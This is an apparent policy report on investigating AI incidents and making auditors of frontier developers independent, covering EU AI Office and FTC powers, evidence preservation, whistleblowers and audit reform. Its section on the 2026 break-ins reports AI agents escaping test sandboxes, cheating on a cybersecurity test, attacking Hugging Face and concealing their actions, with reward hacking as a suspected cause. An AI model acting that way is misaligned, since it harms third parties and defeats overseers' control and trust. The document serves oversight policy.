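The European Commission has had investigative powers over the makers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, and uses them through its AI Office. An investigation can start with a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, an advisory body of 60 independent experts (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). According to RGPD's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the AI Act's strictest class, models with "systemic risk". An alert requires a simple majority of the panel, according to the rules on EUR-Lex. The AI Office doesn't have to act on an alert, and it can open an inquiry without one.

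The European Commission's first formal tool is a request for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. The Commission can demand the documents that the Act already requires a developer to keep, and any other information it needs to check compliance. It must state the purpose of the request, the deadline and the possible fines. The company's lawyers may answer, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. Because the Commission can ask only for what it needs to assess compliance, an official who wants to know why a model misbehaved has to connect the question to a legal duty.

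If the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* also allows evaluations to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

Detailed rules on this access took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. On paper, they go further than nearly all the voluntary arrangements. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can ask for the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. They can inspect and change the system's state during their work. They can also make the company switch off logging of their activity,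 which addresses the concern that a developer could learn the test questions by watching the tests.

These access powers cover the model but don't clearly cover the company's minutes or internal messages, which officials would have to request under Article 91. The Commission may also have trouble finding experts, because it must take into account any contract an expert has had with any AI provider in the previous 12 months. If it applied this rule strictly, it would exclude METR, Apollo Research and many others who have examined frontier models from the inside.

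The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about matters such as its internal tests and safeguards before requesting information or access. The AI Office decides whether to hold one, so a company can't insist on a dialogue to gain time.

### The fine for refusing

Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whether a company breaches the rules, refuses to answer or gives a misleading answer, or refuses to open a model for evaluation. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or denying access to a model, and applies the 3% cap only to other breaches. The 1% figure probably comes from Article 99 of the Act, which covers misleading answers to national authorities and certification bodies.

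The higher cap discourages refusal, since a company can't exchange a large fine for a small one by hiding the evidence. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer whom Stan quotes, points out that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". Delaying may cost a company less than refusing, because Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments but grants only a power to fine. By contrast, under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply.

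### No right to enter the building

The DSA also gives the Commission a power to inspect platforms that it lacks over AI models. Under Article 69 of the DSA, officials can enter a platform's premises, copy its records, seal rooms, and ask staff to explain how its algorithms work. Articles 90 to 94 of the AI Act contain no equivalent, and the new rules on access to models don't add one. The AI Office may have broader powers over finished products, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model, because EU product law lets market surveillance authorities inspect premises. Those powers would be of little use for an unreleased model in a test.

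The Commission's power to compel interviews is less clear. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI company staff during investigations. But Article 91 requires the company and its representatives to answer, and Article 101 lets the Commission fine only companies, so an engineer who declined an interview would apparently face no penalty under either article.

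An unannounced visit lets officials copy records before anyone can alter them, and remote access can't fully replace that. But the lack of an inspection power like the one in the DSA matters less than it seems, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep most of their staff and records in the United States, where EU officials couldn't force entry to an office even with that power. With these companies, the EU has to rely mainly on the threat of a fine or of losing the European market.

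### What the AI Office has done so far

Until August 2026, the AI Office could request access to AI models but could not compel it. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that by May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without getting access. OpenAI had voluntarily offered access to a new model. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access to Mythos, its spokesman avoided the question. In June, Anthropic agreed to grant access.

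The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves the office's formal powers for cases where the dialogues aren't sufficient. Starting with dialogue is reasonable for a small office that needs engineers to explain unfamiliar systems. It also gives companies a reason to cooperate early. According to Mondaq, one group of formal requests went to companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor joined the informal dialogues. Christoph worries that if the dialogues produce only vague assurances, developers will conclude that the office is unwilling to confront them.

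The first formal step, a set of information requests, came within weeks. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them, so Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. Some requests covered copyright and training data, while others, sent to leading developers, covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients and said that several Chinese firms had received binding requests too, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The Scientific Panel held a special meeting the same day about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

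The AI Office then sent both companies questions specifically about the summer's break-ins, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, and which models were responsible. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the questions went out on Friday, 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Anonymous sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* say they were sent in October.

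Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that it was still assessing them on 6 December. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had therefore announced no formal proceedings over the break-ins.

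### Does the Act reach a test?

The likely defence is that the break-ins happened during research. Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) think this puts testing outside the AI Office's powers. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, have also complained that the rules don't cover the testing phase.

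The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman told AFP, as carried by The New Indian Express, that it can enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. Bloomberg's sources suggest a narrower theory, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exclusion in Article 2 doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but that exception gives the Commission little help, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape fits that definition badly. The Commission's case would be stronger if the model was already on sale, because its developer would then have had a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks. It therefore matters which models were responsible and when they were released. According to the law firm Wilson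 Sonsini, developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### Whether the office is big enough

Counts of the AI Office's staff differ. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament in June that the office had more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, where most had technical backgrounds. AP reported in July that 38 more were joining. In October, AFP gave a lower figure of about 125, perhaps because the counts include different people.

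In the safety unit, which matters most here, a few dozen people have to read replies from the world's leading developers while preparing to test models. Benifei considers the staffing nowhere near enough. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a policy group, which recommends having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. The office can hire outside experts for an evaluation, but it still needs staff who know what to ask them.

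### The American consumer-protection inquiry

The United States has no AI regulator with comparable powers, so the main federal inquiry relies on consumer law. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) spokesperson confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The inquiry had reportedly been under way for months.

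Two weeks later the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers past incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Axios reporting cited in The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also plans to question top executives and to send demands to other organisations later.

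An official confirmed in ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive acts and for harm to consumers. The terms "unfair" and "deceptive" come from Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

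Deception looks like the easier case for the FTC to make. If a company advertised careful safeguards while its staff knew that test environments were leaking, the documents the FTC has demanded might prove it. Unfairness is harder because the known break-ins mostly hurt organisations rather than consumers, but the FTC has a useful precedent in its actions against companies that failed to take reasonable steps to secure consumers' data. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone.

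The European Commission can itself fine a company that ignores a request, after giving the company a hearing. The FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce its demand, and the court can then punish continued refusal as contempt. But the FTC can also compel individuals and third parties, whom Article 91 doesn't cover. If it sends demands to evaluators such as METR, it might obtain findings that are confidential under a contract.

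However, the FTC isn't trying to work out how to make frontier models safe. It can establish that a company misled its customers without learning why an agent attacked a stranger's computers. It also usually can't impose a civil penalty for a first unfair or deceptive act unless the company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI disclosed in July began as an attempt to cheat on a cybersecurity test. According to ECO, two models generated more than 700 agents, which joined in the attack. Days later, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models that started from test environments that were supposed to be sealed off. In September, Google said a Gemini model had reached the systems of three real companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Borak also mentions a hacking incident involving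 a Meta model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

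### Notice

An investigator can't begin until someone reports the incident. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the EU's Code of Practice, which most of the large developers have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. California and New York have their own reporting deadlines.

| Rule | Event | Time to notify the authorities |
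|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
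| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

A short reporting deadline does little if the definition of an incident is narrow. In California, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On a plain reading, a company might not have to tell California that its agents had broken into a software platform if nobody was hurt. The European code is better suited to such cases because it explicitly mentions cyberattacks.

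The European deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they never start if the developer's monitoring misses the incident. Legislators could reduce this problem by also giving victims a way to report incidents. Hugging Face, for instance, could examine its own servers without OpenAI's permission.

### Preserving the evidence

After notice of an incident, the most urgent task is to stop anyone from deleting evidence. Companies routinely overwrite logs to save money or protect privacy, and AI developers also keep changing the system under investigation. Someone has to save the exact version of the model, its instructions, its tools and permissions, the network settings of the test, the full transcripts, any alarms, and staff messages about them. An investigator who has only a later version of the model or a repaired test environment may be unable to reproduce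 what happened.

Aviation, which is much better at this, still loses evidence, and this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The cockpit recording was lost because the recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody switched it off in time. Boeing couldn't find records of who had worked on the panel at its factory, and it had overwritten the security video, which it kept for 30 days.

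An early preservation requirement would be an easy improvement for AI oversight. The FTC can already rely on a federal law that makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct an investigation. But that law requires intent, so it doesn't cover routine deletion that nobody thought to stop. A good incident rule would therefore require the developer to preserve the relevant records as soon as it discovers the incident, before any official asks.

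### Working out what happened and why

In October, METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents, following its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR proposes that such inquiries use transcripts, employee interviews, and a study of the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour.

Transcripts are the first evidence an investigator needs because they show what the agent did and in what order. They may also include the agent's written reasoning, though an investigator shouldn't assume this is complete or honest. When hundreds of agents act together, no single transcript covers the whole incident, so the investigator has to align the transcripts by time. The victim's logs are especially valuable here because they record what reached the victim's machines, and the developer can't edit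 or omit them.

Interviews explain why staff acted as they did. A log might show that an alarm went off at 3 a.m. and that nobody stopped the test until noon. Only the staff can say whether they missed the alarm, had learned to ignore alarms of that type, or lacked the authority to stop a test. It helps to interview them separately and soon after the incident, before they settle on a shared account.

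The investigator still has to explain why the model behaved as it did. Suppose that during training the model earned a reward whenever it finished a task, with no check on how it did so. It could then have learned to get round obstacles to earn rewards. An investigator can test this by searching the training records for cheating that was rewarded. Another test is to run versions of the model from before and after the suspect period in a safe copy of the test and compare how often each one misbehaves.

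Comparisons of this kind can also show which conditions matter. According to Tom's Guide, OpenAI found that its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with public ChatGPT's set-up. This suggests that the incident depended heavily on the test conditions, which is some reassurance for ordinary users. But OpenAI produced the figure itself, and such figures take a lot of work to check. By the sampling formula, an investigator needs about 300 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1% of them. If a different set-up makes the behaviour 100 times rarer, the investigator needs about 30,000 reruns for the same chance, on computers that the developer probably controls.

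METR did this work without legal powers, so it could ask for transcripts and interviews but not compel them. The FTC can demand documents under threat of court action but has far less experience analysing how models behave. The EU's rules on appointed experts come closest to combining legal powers with technical expertise, although the Commission has not announced an appointment in these cases.

### The air-crash comparison

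People who want a permanent AI incident investigator often point to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Its staff can enter an accident site, inspect records and issue subpoenas. The board publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but can't order anyone to make them. When it addresses a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

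By the board's long-run count, recipients have satisfactorily adopted a little over 80% of its recommendations. This is impressive for a body that can only recommend. But the board grades the responses itself, easy changes count as much as hard ones, and the figure doesn't show how long adoption took. Around 1970, for example, the board began calling for technology to stop trains automatically. Congress required it on many main lines in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and railways finished installing it in 2020.

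The separation between finding causes and punishing people is probably the model's most useful feature. Parties to a lawsuit can't use the board's reports as evidence in a claim for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute each sentence. Manufacturers join investigations as "parties" and lend their engineers, because the board, like METR, needs people who know the product. But the board writes the analysis, and it can discipline a party. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information from the Alaska Airlines investigation after Boeing discussed non-public details with journalists. METR couldn't cut off OpenAI in this way, because OpenAI supplies the information.

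The comparison between the NTSB and an AI incident board fails in several ways. The most serious is that the NTSB works alongside a strong regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, which can turn a recommendation into a binding rule or ground a type of aircraft. No US agency can routinely do this for frontier AI, so companies could ignore even excellent recommendations from an American AI incident board. In Europe, the AI Office could act on such a board's findings by using its power to require corrective measures.

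Evidence is also harder to obtain after an AI incident than after an air crash. The law requires airliners to carry flight recorders that meet a set standard, whereas AI developers largely decide what to log. A crash is hard to miss, but a break-in by an AI agent can go unnoticed by both the developer and the victim. Unlike an aircraft, an AI agent may also try to conceal what it did, as OpenAI's agents did.

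Speed is also a problem. A major NTSB investigation commonly takes one to two years. If a developer releases a major model roughly every 110 days, a report that took as long would appear three to seven releases after the incident. By then, findings about the model's behaviour would mostly be of historical interest, though findings about leaky test environments or ignored alarms could still be useful. An AI board would need to publish urgent recommendations within weeks, as the NTSB does when it finds a danger that needs immediate action.

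### Protecting people who talk

Only employees know many of the facts about an incident, and they take a risk by volunteering them. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel where people working with AI providers can report possible violations. The AI Act also extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to such reports. The directive bans retaliation and makes an employer who punishes a whistleblower prove that it had another reason. It also protects people who break a confidentiality agreement if they had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal a violation. But most of the relevant staff work in San Francisco under American contracts, and it is doubtful how much these protections help them.

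California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. A network engineer who noticed that a test environment was connected to the internet might not hold a job that SB 53 covers, but California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, including those who give evidence to a public body about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law.

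METR is not a public body, and none of these laws clearly protects an employee who speaks to it. An OpenAI engineer who told both the FTC and METR about the same ignored alarm could be legally protected for speaking to the FTC but have only the company's permission to rely on when speaking to METR. The dismissals at OpenAI will have made that difference clear to the remaining staff.

A subpoena also protects employees, because someone who has to testify can't easily be accused of disloyalty for doing so. The AI Office lacks the FTC's power to compel individuals in this way. For voluntary interviews, legislators could add approved outside investigators to the list of people employees may safely speak to. Companies would object that this exposes their trade secrets to organisations they didn't choose. The EU's rules offer a model for addressing this, since experts appointed by the Commission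 must accept confidentiality duties and maintain approved security before they see anything. Legislators could make the same requirements a condition of approving outside investigators.

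## Who chooses, pays and can remove the overseer

Companies prefer to choose their own investigators, partly to protect trade secrets. A company that chooses its overseer can also influence a report without editing it.

Suppose Larkfield needs an auditor and interviews three firms. One of them keeps asking why the danger threshold is 90%, so Larkfield hires another. Larkfield pays the firm a flat $1 million a year whatever the audit finds, which is too little for much testing, and decides every year whether to hire it again. The firm's consulting arm earns $20 million a year by installing Larkfield's models at banks. The lead auditor would like a job at Larkfield, where salaries are three times as high. The firm also uses Larkfield's unreleased models in its own research, and Larkfield can end that access at any time.

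A harsh report wouldn't reduce this year's fee, but the audit firm could lose next year's fee, the consulting work and the research access, and the lead auditor could lose the job. These risks could soften the report even if nobody at Larkfield threatens the auditor or edits a draft. A ban on payment tied to results wouldn't remove them.

It is hard to study whether such pressures change what auditors report, because outsiders seldom know what an honest report would have contained. The best evidence comes from factories in western India.

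### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and waste water, and reports to the plant and the regulator. Plants said they paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some of them.

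The sample was all 473 plants that needed an audit from a private firm in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a new system, and the rest carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
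- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made unannounced checks at some plants in the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. The auditors' figures clustered just under the limit, where a plant would pass without attracting attention.

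The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting remained, since dust readings still clustered under the limit more than they should have. Audit firms that worked in both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations below that of the other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. This result is less solid than the one on reporting because it is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues cap the most extreme readings, the effect shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made the cuts,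 probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

Every plant in the new system got all the reforms, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the reforms depend on each other. If the pool had paid more without checks, auditors could have pocketed the extra money. With checks alone, plants could still have shopped for a lenient auditor. Random assignment at the old price would have left auditors unable to afford the measurements.

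### From 473 factories to a handful of developers

The old system's failure is the finding that applies most easily to AI, because the system had strict written rules. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, a firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor could lose its certificate over a false report. But the regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. The independence rules did little good because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work.

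The remedy is harder to transfer to AI. In the first year, 42 audit firms served the plants in the sample, so a firm that lost one client could look for others. If only five developers need audits, an auditor that offends one of them risks a fifth of its market. Duflo and colleagues note, however, that auditors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, though recent American history suggests to them that this isn't enough without a regulator.

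Random assignment also achieves less when there are few auditors to choose from. A new auditor may need months to learn a developer's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning a client's business takes a lot of work.

Pollution is unusually easy to check, because two teams can take the same measurement at the same chimney a few days apart. A second team could check an AI compliance audit similarly. Adequacy assessments depend more on opinion. If auditors earned a bonus for agreeing with a second assessor, both might learn to give the conventional answer.

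Back-checks can still work with few companies if the checker samples findings instead of companies. Suppose an audit contains 200 factual findings and a second team repeats a random 20% of them. The chance of catching at least one of *k* false findings is roughly 1 − 0.8^*k*, which is 67% for five false findings and 89% for ten. The developer would have to give the second team the same access as the first, whereas the colleges in Gujarat could measure a plant's emissions without notice.

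Gujarat's regulator also had a record of punishing plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that later submitted audits. No AI regulator has a comparable record with frontier developers, so more honest audits might change developers' behaviour less than they changed the plants'.

### Accenture and METR

Accenture, the consulting firm Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, has several of the ties in the Larkfield example. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* describes the deal, announced on 18 September 2026. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes trying to make Anthropic's models misbehave. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term the money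 should come from "pooled or government sources".

Accenture also helps sell Anthropic's products. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. Their first joint product helps companies adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Anthropic. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic also told Reuters that it has kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. If that applies to Faculty, Anthropic can block reports by an evaluator that it chose and pays, and whose parent company it does business with.

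Accenture has annual revenue of around $70 billion, so losing Anthropic as a client would hurt it much less than it would hurt a small firm. It can also supply far more staff than a nonprofit. But the team that does the evaluation may depend on the contract even if the parent company doesn't. Nobody has shown that the commercial ties have biased Faculty's work, though outsiders would have trouble detecting it if they had.

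Other large firms have similar ties. Anthropic lists Deloitte and PwC alongside Accenture as partners. Anthropic's *KPMG integrates Claude across its core business and workforce* (2026) announces an alliance that gives more than 276,000 KPMG employees access to Claude. Three of the four largest accounting firms are therefore Anthropic's business partners. A strict ban on auditors doing other business with the companies they audit would bar all three from auditing Anthropic. They could still audit OpenAI, but they would be judging their partner's main rival.

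METR raises its own money and says it takes none from AI companies or their executives, so it has no fee to lose if it criticises Anthropic. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. Much of METR's work still depends on access to models and records, which a company can withdraw more easily than donors can withdraw committed money. A company can also influence the text of an evaluation it doesn't pay for. Tom's Guide reports that METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final version.

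AFP notes that critics, including David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR refuses company money, but that addresses only part of this criticism. People can have friends or former colleagues at a company that doesn't pay them, and a donor might own shares in a developer or have firm views about how fast AI should advance. An evaluator can reduce the problem by having many donors and naming them.

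Donations are also a weak basis for permanent oversight. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest at least 28 times what METR raised in those six months. Donors can pay for several deep assessments, but probably not for continuous review of every frontier developer, and they can lose interest. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, says that "you need a viable business model for this". METR's funding makes it more independent than Accenture, but this funding model would be hard to extend to the whole industry.

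### What the open letter and the laws would forbid

The researchers' public letter on embedded evaluators, published the day Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, also set minimum conditions on money and ownership. Its conditions, according to AFP, are that no frontier developer should own or govern an evaluator or have other significant commercial business with it, and that no payment or reward should depend on the findings. These conditions would still allow a developer to pay a flat fee, but Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would very probably break them.

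The statutes cover less about who chooses, pays and can remove the overseer than the letter does. The Illinois General Assembly and the U.S. House of Representatives set the same independence rules for their compliance audits, while the FRONTIER Act leaves most of the rules for IVOs to the Under Secretary.

| | Compliance audits (Illinois SB 315 and FRONTIER Act) | IVO assessments (FRONTIER Act) |
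|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | The developer | The developer, from organisations with a federal licence |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, under rules not yet written |
| Payment tied to results | Banned | No explicit ban in the section on IVOs |
| Disclosure | The audit report lists conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them | The IVO reports its funding and revenue, and checks its own staff and leaders for conflicts |
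| Loss of licence | Neither law licenses these auditors | The Under Secretary must revoke the licence on any of several grounds |

The Illinois Act doesn't define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would surely count, but a court might not count a consulting contract or a joint sales group. The Act also doesn't limit how long an auditor can serve or require a waiting period before an auditor takes a job with the developer. A developer that replaces a critical auditor doesn't have to explain why. Publicly traded American companies have to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when they change auditors and disclose certain disagreements with the former auditor. Illinois could copy this requirement at almost no cost.

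The licensing rules in the FRONTIER Act make leniency riskier for an IVO. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that lost its independence, submitted a misleading plan or seriously departed from its plan. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it could show that it had found the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer didn't make. This exception is sensible, but it gives an IVO a reason to protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, which could make the important ones harder to notice.

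The bill would also let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings, much like Gujarat's back-checks. But it doesn't set a minimum number of these checks or require a different IVO to do them. If the Under Secretary never ordered one, IVOs would be much like auditors in the old Gujarat system, who could lose their certificates but had little reason to expect it.

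### Paying from a common pool

Under a pooled levy, developers would pay into a fund according to a formula, and the fund would pay the auditors. Developers could afford this. Those that would need an IVO have each spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so a levy of 0.1% of that spending would raise at least $3.3 million a year from each. Brundage and colleagues expect their most demanding audits to cost roughly that much, several million dollars. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers fees to cover the cost of a federal register, and Congress could extend those fees to fund audits.

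A levy would also let expert nonprofits take on required audits without looking for donors. But whoever controls the fund can cut off a critic, whether that is the developers acting jointly or a government agency. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an online forum post, suggests that nonprofit auditors should combine money from companies, governments and donors, so that no single funder is indispensable, and keep companies off their boards. Meta created a trust to fund its Oversight Board, which separates the board's money from the company's daily decisions.

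A levy alone wouldn't be enough. Duflo and colleagues point out that if plants still chose their auditors, they could shop for favourable ones even if a central pool paid the fees.

### Letting a regulator assign the auditor

A regulator could instead pick each developer's auditor at random from a list of qualified organisations, for a term of perhaps three years. The auditor would have much less to fear from the company or the officials if neither could end the term early without stating a reason.

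The main practical problem with a random draw is expertise. A company whose models pose their greatest risks in biology might get an auditor that mostly knows cybersecurity. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or use subcontractors when they lack a skill, and a regulator could require this before putting an organisation on the list. Developers would also have to admit auditors they hadn't picked. They could reasonably object to an auditor with ties to a competitor, but the regulator should decide whether the objection is valid.

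An administration that distrusts the leading evaluators could also leave them off the list or fill it with friendly firms, and drawing at random from that list would not remove the bias. Listing more organisations would help. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who welcomed embedded evaluators, has also warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight.

An auditor who is assigned to a developer and paid from a levy may still hope for a job with that developer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and auditing, in both directions. Most experts in the field work for the developers, so a long ban could leave the auditors short of staff. Making auditors wait a year before joining a company they have just audited would deal with the most obvious conflict and have less effect on staffing.

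### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues also want policymakers to set up a nonprofit "auditor of auditors". Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or bar them. Fees on public companies and brokers pay for most of it, and the SEC appoints its members and approves its standards and budget. The AI version would also need government approval for its standards and could revoke an auditor's accreditation, but Brundage and colleagues want it to adapt as quickly as a private organisation.

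Such a body would supply the back-checks used in Gujarat, but not the random assignment or the central payment. American companies still choose and pay their auditors, though listed companies must leave the choice to a committee of independent directors. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the reform didn't pass. By their reasoning, inspections would have limited effect as long as auditors could win business by being lenient.

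The PCAOB can spread its costs over thousands of companies and hundreds of audit firms. An AI board might oversee fewer than ten auditors and would compete with them and with the developers for the same experts. It would probably be cheaper to start with a small inspection team in the office that licenses IVOs, and to create a separate board once there are enough auditors to inspect.

A board of this kind can have conflicts of interest too. Between 2015 and 2017, people at the accounting firm KPMG got confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB staff whom KPMG had hired. The firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges over this and other misconduct. An AI developer's auditor would have the same reason to want to know in advance which findings the board planned to repeat.

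The PCAOB has its own source of income, but this hasn't protected it from politics. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that the SEC needed good cause to remove the board's members. The SEC removed the chair in 2021, a few months after a change of president, and the next chair left in 2025 after another change of president. That year the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the final law left this out. An American AI board could be equally exposed, so developers have good reason to keep giving access to independently funded evaluators even after official auditors exist.

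## Annual transparency reports and their uses

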